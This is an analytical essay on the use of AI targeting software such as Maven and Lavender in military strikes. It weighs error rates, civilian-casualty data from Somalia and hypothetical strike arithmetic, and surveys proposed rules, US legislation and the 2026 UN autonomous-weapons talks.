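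Bo's main objection is that comparing people with machines is artificial, because most armed forces combine the two. Programmers choose what the software looks for, other people label its training data, and officers act on the results, so all of them can contribute to a single mistake. She borrows the term "forced error" from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik for a human mistake that earlier parts of the system made inevitable. An officer who approves an attack on a school because every record lists it as a barracks has arguably made a forced error.

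Without statistics on how often people err, Heller can't show that machines would err less, and his opponents can't show that they would err more. One could put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new way of killing. That argument was strong in 2017, but it is weaker now that more than 100,000 people use Maven, because removing the software would also have unknown effects on civilians.

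Researchers can still compare error rates when human and machine errors are mixed. They can count the wrong strikes by a targeting staff that has the software and by one that doesn't, without deciding who or what was at fault. In that comparison, Heller's case fits autonomous weapons better than Maven. If no person stands between the software and the attack, nobody can defer to the software too readily. People using decision-support software can, and many participants in the experiments on automation bias did. Bo believes that systems such as Lavender have even more potential for error than autonomous weapons because of their speed and scale, but she gives no measurements to support this.

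### Somalia before and after Maven

Field results might settle this question, which arguments about human nature can't. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to find such results, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). *Maven's dawn* reports that US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia received Maven's computer vision in December 2017, when Airwars had already been recording US strikes in the country for years. It compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated by dividing those counts.

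| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Airwars builds such counts from military statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media posts, as The Intercept (2020) explained when the group first released its Somalia data.

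Civilian deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. It rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to a little over one in five of 153 (about 32). If we treat the strikes as a random sample, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

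Shabibi's investigation also identifies looser rules for strikes as a possible cause. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Oladipo (2026) also describes this change in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. Even without any software, looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

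The timing suggests that they did. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* counts 19 US strikes in Somalia in 2016. Airwars counts 64 for the two years up to December 2017, which leaves about 45 for the second year, so the pace more than doubled before Maven arrived. Over the next two years it rose further, to about 76 a year. These figures come from different sources, so the comparison is rough. But a January 2018 report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, also found that strikes in Yemen and Somalia more than tripled in Trump's first year, which was nearly over when Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle.

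Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 air operations in those countries. The investigation likewise linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm a commander may accept.

A different choice of periods reverses the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives earlier Airwars figures by presidency. Under Bush and Obama, 67 strikes and ground operations led to at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, or 0.88 per operation. Under Trump, 276 led to at least 134, or 0.49 per operation. Most of Trump's first term came after Maven's arrival, so a defender of the software could use these figures to claim that harm per operation had almost halved, but that inference would be as weak as the opposite one.

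The two minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the 91 that Airwars' page gives as the minimum for the whole period since 2007. Either the analysis includes incidents with weaker evidence or Airwars has revised its figures.

The biggest obstacle is that the number of strikes involving Maven is secret. In April 2018 an American strike team in Somalia mistook a woman and a child for one adult man (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The mistake falls within the "after" period and looks like an ordinary human misreading of video, but outsiders can't check whether software had marked anything on the screen. Journalists can't request the records either, because Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to Lawfare. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

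Only outsiders are unable to trace whether AI played a part in a strike. When Airwars asked whether AI had caused an error in a US strike in Iraq in February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The military can evidently trace this for one strike, so it could presumably do so for 153 strikes.

Shabibi is therefore right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but this is a modest claim. These counts would look much the same if the software had halved misidentifications while the looser rules doubled them, if neither had made any difference, or if Maven had made matters slightly worse. Still, early Maven should have had an advantage in Somalia, because its developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. In unfamiliar terrain, the first models correctly detected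 fewer than 30 percent of objects, and at times fewer than 10 percent, according to Katrina Manson's book. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reported reply includes no figures.

Manson also offers a reason for starting in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". The risks to Somalis were as high as anywhere, so in terms of the cost threshold, someone had given less weight to a false positive there.

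### The vehicle near Barisha

In Shabibi's other case, a single strike, the software's role is at least partly known. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

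As far as the published account shows, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, the error came afterwards, when someone decided that three men in a vehicle near the raid were a threat. In an accuracy test, the detection would count as a success for Maven and the classification as the commander's error.

But without the detection, the three men would probably have driven home. Better sensors can cause wrongful deaths by giving people more things to misjudge, even if the software identifies every object correctly. They can also save lives, since a vehicle full of fighters might otherwise have reached the compound unnoticed. A comparison limited to the software's mistakes would miss both effects, which is another reason to compare whole targeting processes.

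### Ten times as many strikes

Faster software changes the number of strikes more directly than the error rate. In a hypothetical case, analysts working alone propose 500 targets, and 10 percent are wrong. With the software they propose 5,000, of which 5 percent are wrong, and the force attacks all of them. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets proposed rises from 50 to 250.

| | Strikes | Share wrong | Wrong strikes | Real targets hit |
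|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| With software | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 4,750 |
| Analysts alone, until they have hit as many real targets | about 5,280 | 10% | about 530 | 4,750 |

A defender can correctly say that the error rate has halved, and a critic that there have been five times as many wrong strikes. Which matters more depends on what the force would have done without the software. If it had to destroy those 4,750 targets to end the war, analysts alone would have taken much longer and made about 530 wrong strikes, so the software prevented about 280. If the force would have stopped after destroying 450 targets, the software added 200 wrong strikes.

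The rise in output can be very large. Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures for attack, while Lavender recommends people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. He was comparing ordinary years with a war, which exaggerates the change, and he gave no error rates. But even if output rose only from 50 targets a year to 1,000, the error rate would have to fall to a twentieth of its earlier level to keep the number of wrong targets the same.

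Defenders reply that the additional strikes may be militarily necessary, or may save civilians by shortening the war. This can be true, particularly of strikes on launchers that are firing at towns. If each of the 200 additional wrong strikes kills three people, 600 in all, and the war otherwise kills 50 civilians a day, the additional strikes would have to shorten the war by at least 12 days to save as many people as the wrong ones kill. The planners would need some reason to expect that before they started.

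They would also need to show that the later targets matter as much as the earlier ones. A staff that can manage only 500 targets will usually choose the most important. The next 4,500 are likely to contribute less to ending the war, and the evidence for many of them may be weaker. According to the officers who described Lavender, the army used the software to target junior members as well as the senior commanders on its old list.

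### A machine that errs half as often

Suppose careful tests show that a machine wrongly marks half as many people and places as targets as analysts do, misses no more real targets, and leads to the same number of strikes. If 50 of every 500 strikes were wrong when analysts chose the targets, 25 would be wrong with the machine.

Someone who opposes AI in targeting only because its mistakes kill people would have to support using this machine, because keeping it out would mean 25 more wrong strikes in every 500. Likewise, a general who defends the software because it is more accurate would have to give it up if the tests had shown twice as many errors.

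Other critics can consistently reject it because their objections don't depend on the error rate. Heyns (2017), a lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, described the prospect as "death by algorithm" and denied that a robot's autonomy is comparable to that of a free moral agent. That objection would still apply if AI halved the number of errors. The law article *Programmed to Obey* (2025) takes no side on whether autonomous weapons can outperform people, because its argument is relevant either way. People worried about responsibility or escalation could also keep their position if AI made fewer errors.

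Even a critic who cares only about results could reasonably ask how bad the mistakes are and who suffers from them. If the analysts' 50 errors were mostly empty warehouses and the machine's 25 include several schools, the machine's errors could kill more people even though there are fewer of them. Or suppose 5 of the analysts' 50 errors hit drivers and reporters, whose movements resemble a courier's, but 20 of the machine's 25 do. The danger to drivers and reporters would then have quadrupled even though the total number of errors had halved.

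People may also hold the machine to a stricter standard than they do the analysts. Bo cites medical research in which people tolerated errors less when AI made them. Part of this is prejudice, because the van driver's death is the same harm whether a person or a machine misjudged him. But the stricter standard also has a sounder basis. An analyst's bad habit affects only the cases on his desk, while a software fault recurs wherever the same kind of picture comes up, perhaps in hundreds of places on one day. However, engineers who find the fault can repair every copy at once, which nobody can do with hundreds of analysts.

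"The same number of strikes" may be the hardest condition to meet. If the machine halves the error rate but the force doubles its strikes, civilians gain nothing. At 1,500 strikes, the more accurate machine would produce 75 wrong ones, 25 more than the analysts did before. Armed forces buy this software largely for its speed, and Palantir's customers have not promised to limit their strikes to the previous number. A critic who accepts the machine because of its error rate therefore has reason to ask for a limit on the number of targets too.

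### What a fair comparison would measure

A laboratory test could start with a few thousand images and target folders for which investigators have established the truth from evidence withheld from the analysts and the software. Real targets should be as rare in the set as in the intended search, and the set should include decoys, snowy scenes and people who are merely related to couriers. One group of analysts would work alone and another with the software, both with the time they normally get, and the software would also run by itself. This design answers Bo because it tests analysts and software together, as armies actually use them.

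The testers have to count both false positives and missed targets. Suppose the analysts wrongly mark 50 non-targets and miss 50 real targets, while the machine wrongly marks 25 and misses 300. If each error is weighted as that commander would weight it, with 9 for a wrongful killing and 1 for a missed target, the analysts' weighted total is 500 and the machine's is 525. The machine is therefore slightly worse, even though it makes half as many false positives. A developer could produce such a result in an afternoon by raising the threshold for marking a target, and then advertise only the drop in false positives.

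Laboratory results wouldn't reflect the pressure of war or any change in the number of strikes, so the armed forces would also need field data. Software reaches units at different times anyway, so a command could draw lots for the order and compare units that had the software with similar units still waiting for it, under the same rules of engagement. That would remove the main weakness of the Somalia analysis. The command would record whether software had found each target, ranked it or only displayed it. Investigators who didn't know which units had the software would establish what each strike had hit, and report the number of wrong strikes per hundred and per month, and the number of people killed in them.

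The command would need to investigate about 430 strikes in each group to have a four in five chance of telling a 10 percent error rate from a 5 percent one. Airwars recorded 217 strikes in Somalia over four years, which would have been too few even if the Pentagon had disclosed which of them involved Maven.

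## Which uses the argument rules out

Suppose a critic has proved all four premises for one system: it searches a large population for rare targets, nobody knows its error rate, reviewers let most of its mistakes through, and analysts working without it would do less harm. The force should then stop attacking people based on that system's output. But it could also narrow the search, measure the errors or fix the review, and other AI tools in the same headquarters may have none of these faults. Whether the premises justify "keep AI out" therefore depends on which uses "AI" covers, and at least six rules are possible.

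### From a total ban to any lawful use

| Rule | What has to be true | What a force could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in targeting | All four premises, for every AI tool the staff use | Choose targets as it did before 2017 |
| No AI classification of people | All four premises, for software that marks people | Use software to find launchers and ships |
| No autonomous weapons | Errors kill, and their rate is high or unknown; rarity strengthens the case | Let an officer approve a list of people that software compiled |
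| AI only after field tests against a stated error limit | Errors kill, and nobody yet knows their rate | Use any system that passes, under the conditions of the test |
| AI with human review | Errors kill, but reviewers catch enough of them | Use untested software if a person approves each target |
| Any lawful use | Existing law already deals with the errors | Anything the law of war permits |

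Justifying the first three rules also requires evidence that people would do less harm without the software. The rules are only roughly in order of strictness, because a ban on classifying people would allow a weapon that finds and attacks tanks by itself, and a ban on autonomous weapons would allow Lavender.

The evidence falls far short of justifying a total ban. A ban would cover software that estimates blast damage or maps the civilians around a target, though these tools don't mark anyone for attack. It would also have ruled out the image-comparison software that could have found the new walls at the school in Minab. The practical argument for a total ban is that an inspector can establish whether a headquarters uses AI more easily than what an officer did with its output, and that uses tend to spread, as Maven's did from labelling video to recommending targets. But this argument is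 about enforcement and doesn't depend on any of the premises about error rates.

The evidence better fits a ban on classifying people. Sensors record where a man's phone goes but not whether he belongs to an armed group, and the Israeli officers who used Lavender disagreed about who counted as a member. In a search of a whole population, nearly everyone is a non-target. The case is weaker when a force starts from a good tip, so a critic might limit the ban to broad searches. Either version would have to cover software that flags a house because of its residents' phone calls, since that software classifies the residents even if it lists only addresses.

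The case for banning autonomous weapons doesn't need the premise about reviewers, but the strength of the other premises depends on what the weapon attacks. Few civilian objects fly at a warship as fast as a missile does, so most of what a defensive system examines may be real targets, and the crew may not have time to check its classifications. Even these systems call for caution, because Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

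The premise that nobody knows the error rate most directly supports field testing, which would measure it. The limit would depend on the harm done by each of the two kinds of error, and a pass would no longer be valid once the force changed the threshold, the region or the kind of target. Anna Hehir, who campaigns on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, observes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that under the law, civilian harm is assessed strike by strike, so a force could carry out 1,000 lawful strikes in a day and still kill thousands of civilians. A limit on the error rate would likewise allow many wrong strikes if the force carried out enough strikes, so the total number of wrong strikes would also need a cap.

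A force can justify relying on human review only if the fourth premise is false for its own reviewers. The West Point cadets rejected most bad advice when they had a guide to check it against, which is evidence that this is possible, but the reviewers of the Minab target had no such guide.

Supporters of "any lawful use" can agree that errors kill people, but they think the law already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions, whatever tools they use. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander who doesn't know how often the software is wrong will find it hard to explain why relying on it was reasonable.

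### Software that may only object

A classifier that is dangerous in one role can be useful in another. For example, a force could let AI question or remove targets that people have proposed, but never add one. If the software wrongly removes a target, the force misses a real one. As long as people work as before, the software can't increase the number of wrong strikes.

Suppose staff working without AI propose 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. The software flags 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 real ones as wrong, and the force drops them all. That leaves 895 targets, of which 40, or about 4 percent, are wrong. If a wrongful killing counts as 9 and a missed target as 1, the weighted total of errors falls from 900 to 405. Even if the software flagged only real targets, the force would still make only the original 100 wrong strikes, whereas bad software that can add targets could raise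 that number.

Targets that the software wrongly removes can still do harm. A launcher, for example, may fire on a town. An enemy who knew that the software dropped anything marked as a school on a public map could mark its barracks as schools. Both are reasons to let software flag a target for fresh intelligence, but not to let it delete the target without human approval.

A commander can also undo the rule by insisting on a fixed number of strikes. If staff replace the 105 dropped targets with others from further down the list, and 20 percent of the replacements are wrong, the number of wrong strikes rises again, from 40 to 61. The software hasn't proposed any of the new targets, but it has moved them up the list by flagging others as possible errors. Software that ranks targets has the same problem, because moving one target down moves others up.

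The rule is harder to apply to a no-strike check. Suppose software compares each proposed target with lists of schools, clinics and mosques, and raises an alert if it finds a match. Formally, it can only flag a target, not clear one. But reviewers may come to treat the lack of an alert as clearance, much as some officers at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike. The table uses invented numbers and starts from 100 wrongly proposed targets.

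| Situation | Wrong targets the software removes | Share of the rest that reviewers catch | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| Good check, reviewers as careful as before | 60 | 50% | 20 |
| Good check, reviewers treat silence as clearance | 60 | 10% | 36 |
| Weak check, reviewers treat silence as clearance | 30 | 10% | 63 |

In the last row, the force makes 13 more wrong strikes than it would have made without the software, even though the software added nothing to the list. With reviewers this complacent, the check has to remove more than 44 of the 100 wrong targets to make up for the care they no longer take. The extra deaths come from reviewers taking less care, which the asymmetric rule doesn't prevent because it limits only what the software can do.

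A check is especially likely to be weak if it searches the wrong records, as one limited to the American target database would have done at Minab. Designers could help by showing reviewers the check's objections but never a green "clear" mark. The force could also plant known errors in the folders, switch the check off for a random half of the folders without telling reviewers which, and compare how many errors they catch in each half. If reviewers catch fewer with the check on, the force can calculate whether the check still saves more people than it endangers.

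### Campaigners, the Red Cross and the AI companies

Most campaigners want a rule that falls between a ban on classifying people and a ban on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots seeks to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to diplomats in Geneva, the coalition argues that accountability requires meaningful human control, which in turn requires users to understand how the system works. Better test results alone wouldn't satisfy the coalition, since an operator may not understand even an accurate weapon. But requiring users to understand the system would address the fourth premise, because a reviewer who doesn't know what information the software uses can hardly know when to doubt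 it. These prohibitions cover only weapons, whereas the researchers who wrote to Google in 2018 also objected to software that supports a human decision.

The Red Cross takes a similar position but is more precise about which objects autonomous weapons may target. In a working paper for the same talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting others to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a school becomes a military objective only if fighters use it for military purposes. This distinction fits the error-cost argument because a sensor can detect a tank's shape, which doesn't change from day to day, but software would need recent information about what people are doing inside a school to classify it correctly.

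One of the ICRC's legal reasons for the ban on targeting people is the danger to wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. A weapon can correctly identify a soldier when it launches and be wrong a minute later, when he has raised his hands. An accuracy figure from still photographs wouldn't include that error. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, which addresses the premise about field error rates. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* adds that users probably won't know who or what these weapons will strike.

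Hehir relies on the error-cost argument more heavily than either of them. She cites errors that cascade undetected, automation bias, and the number of targets that staff have to verify, and one of her demands is that systems be verified as reliable before use. But she also writes that the risks won't disappear if the systems improve, because a weapon that could reliably tell one person from another would suit assassins and repressive governments. This second objection would be stronger against a perfect classifier, so it doesn't depend on error costs.

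Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon concerns its own model, Claude. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that the US military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. They describe a standoff that followed over whether Anthropic could restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for operating autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which is the loosest rule in the table.

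A company could refuse to allow its models in autonomous weapons because today's models make too many mistakes, in which case good enough results in field tests should end its refusal. It could also refuse because it believes no machine should decide to kill, and then no test result would matter. The restriction looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic's argument depends on reliability. In either case, it doesn't cover decision support. Lyngaas reports in CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Claude helped to flag potential targets for commanders in the war with Iran. In that kind of use, civilians' safety depends on the reviewers. The surveillance restriction covers Americans, so a search like SKYNET's through Pakistani phone records would fall outside it.

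OpenAI's position is less clear. Toh and Ayoub report that Applied Intuition, a maker of autonomous software, plans to use an OpenAI model in a prototype for directing drone swarms. The model would translate a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones. It would not classify targets, so only a total ban would clearly exclude this use. A translation error, such as "south of the river" for "north of the river", could still kill the wrong people, but the error-cost argument as critics usually state it doesn't cover such a mistake. One contractor's plan doesn't establish which rule OpenAI supports. Hehir counts 1,035 employees of Google and OpenAI among those who have called for strong rules on military AI.

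*Stop Saying “AI”* argues that objections to one kind of military system often don't transfer to another, so regulators should name the system and its use rather than reach a single verdict on all of them. Automation bias is a good objection to software that recommends targets, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a weapon with no reviewer, and it hardly applies to a program that forecasts demand for spare parts. The paper adds that the conditions of use usually matter more than the system itself in judging whether a use is permissible.

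This counts heavily against a total ban and much less against the narrower rules, which already name a use. It also makes those rules harder to write, because a single product can contain many systems. The paper's example is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image recognition, text analysis, automatic alerts and a plain-English query tool. A regulator who approved or banned the whole platform would be treating functions with quite different error costs the same way. The asymmetric rule avoids this by applying to each function separately. It would allow the platform to be used to challenge a proposed target but not to nominate one.

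### Human judgment in American rules

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Lyngaas reports that the directive is still in effect and that "appropriate" remains open to interpretation.

That requirement concerns the design of weapon systems. Maven can recommend a building as a target without firing anything, so the requirement doesn't clearly cover the recommendation, even if it covers the missile that follows. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use almost the same phrase about officials' use of AI in general, which would include decision support, but the phrase is just as vague there. Lyngaas reports that, beyond these policies, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits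 on where in the process they may use AI.

The judgment requirement only partly addresses the fourth premise. It gives a person the chance to catch a mistake but sets no minimum catch rate, and an officer with 20 seconds and no independent evidence might count as exercising judgment. It also sets no limit on field errors and doesn't distinguish searching a depot from searching a country. A Pentagon official told CNN that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. This establishes whom to blame for a wrongful strike but doesn't make one less likely. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons, and that the companies' ownership of the software raises doubts about whether the military has the data to monitor performance.

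Members of Congress proposed several stricter rules in 2026. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Democrats and a Republican introduced in the House in July, comes closest to the error-cost argument. It would require human oversight of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. For five years after enactment, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt, which makes sense if most objects these systems engage are missiles.

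The verification rule tries to make the second test independent of the first, which is what a reviewer most needs. But the version in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) only requires a second source "not generated exclusively by AI", so an AI summary that an analyst had edited might qualify. A source produced without AI can also be wrong. People produced the record that listed the Minab school as a naval facility, so a commander could have complied with the rule by using that record to verify an AI recommendation. Requiring recent evidence from outside the target database would have been a better safeguard in that case. The journal's own objection is that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

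Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* explains that the bill would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and require detailed records of how the military selected targets. The bill covers weapons that select and engage targets without further input, even if a supervisor can override them. The Debrief reports that it also provides for reviews of reliability and of the risks to civilians. These provisions address the premise about unknown error rates, and the records would let investigators check whether software had proposed a target that turned out to be a school. Giving a commander the final say adds little unless the commander has enough time and evidence to judge the target.

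O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. The House version would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could supply some of the missing data on field errors, though a register of known mistakes can't by itself yield an error rate. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own.

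Decision support got more attention at a hearing in Washington on 16 September. The congressional hosts included it in the scope of *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), alongside autonomous targeting tools, and invited witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the members human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This is almost exactly the fourth premise, and it is a criticism of both the Pentagon's policy and bills that would mainly require human approval. The following week, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported a letter in which Democratic lawmakers expressed concern that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead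 of governance, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

### What the UN talks decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The chair of a group of government experts told a UN (2026) meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

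Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version omits the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The reference to reliability was the one most directly linked to the premise about field errors. Traceability might have helped Airwars in Somalia, where nobody outside the military could establish which strikes had involved Maven. The negotiators also removed references to design and development, when engineers can still change a weapon cheaply after a bad test.

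States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. A UN transcript records Türkiye saying that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Under that reading, a commander could exercise judgment once, when choosing the area and type of target, and leave every later classification to the weapon.

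The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries had supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and that the conference settled on "develop".

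The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

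Even a binding treaty might not cover most of the software in this dispute. The experts' December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Lavender and Maven identify and recommend targets, which a person then approves. The talks therefore concern weapons that have no human reviewer, and each state decides how good the review must be in decision-support systems. Unless the final instrument defines human control more strictly, a state could exempt a system by adding an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds.
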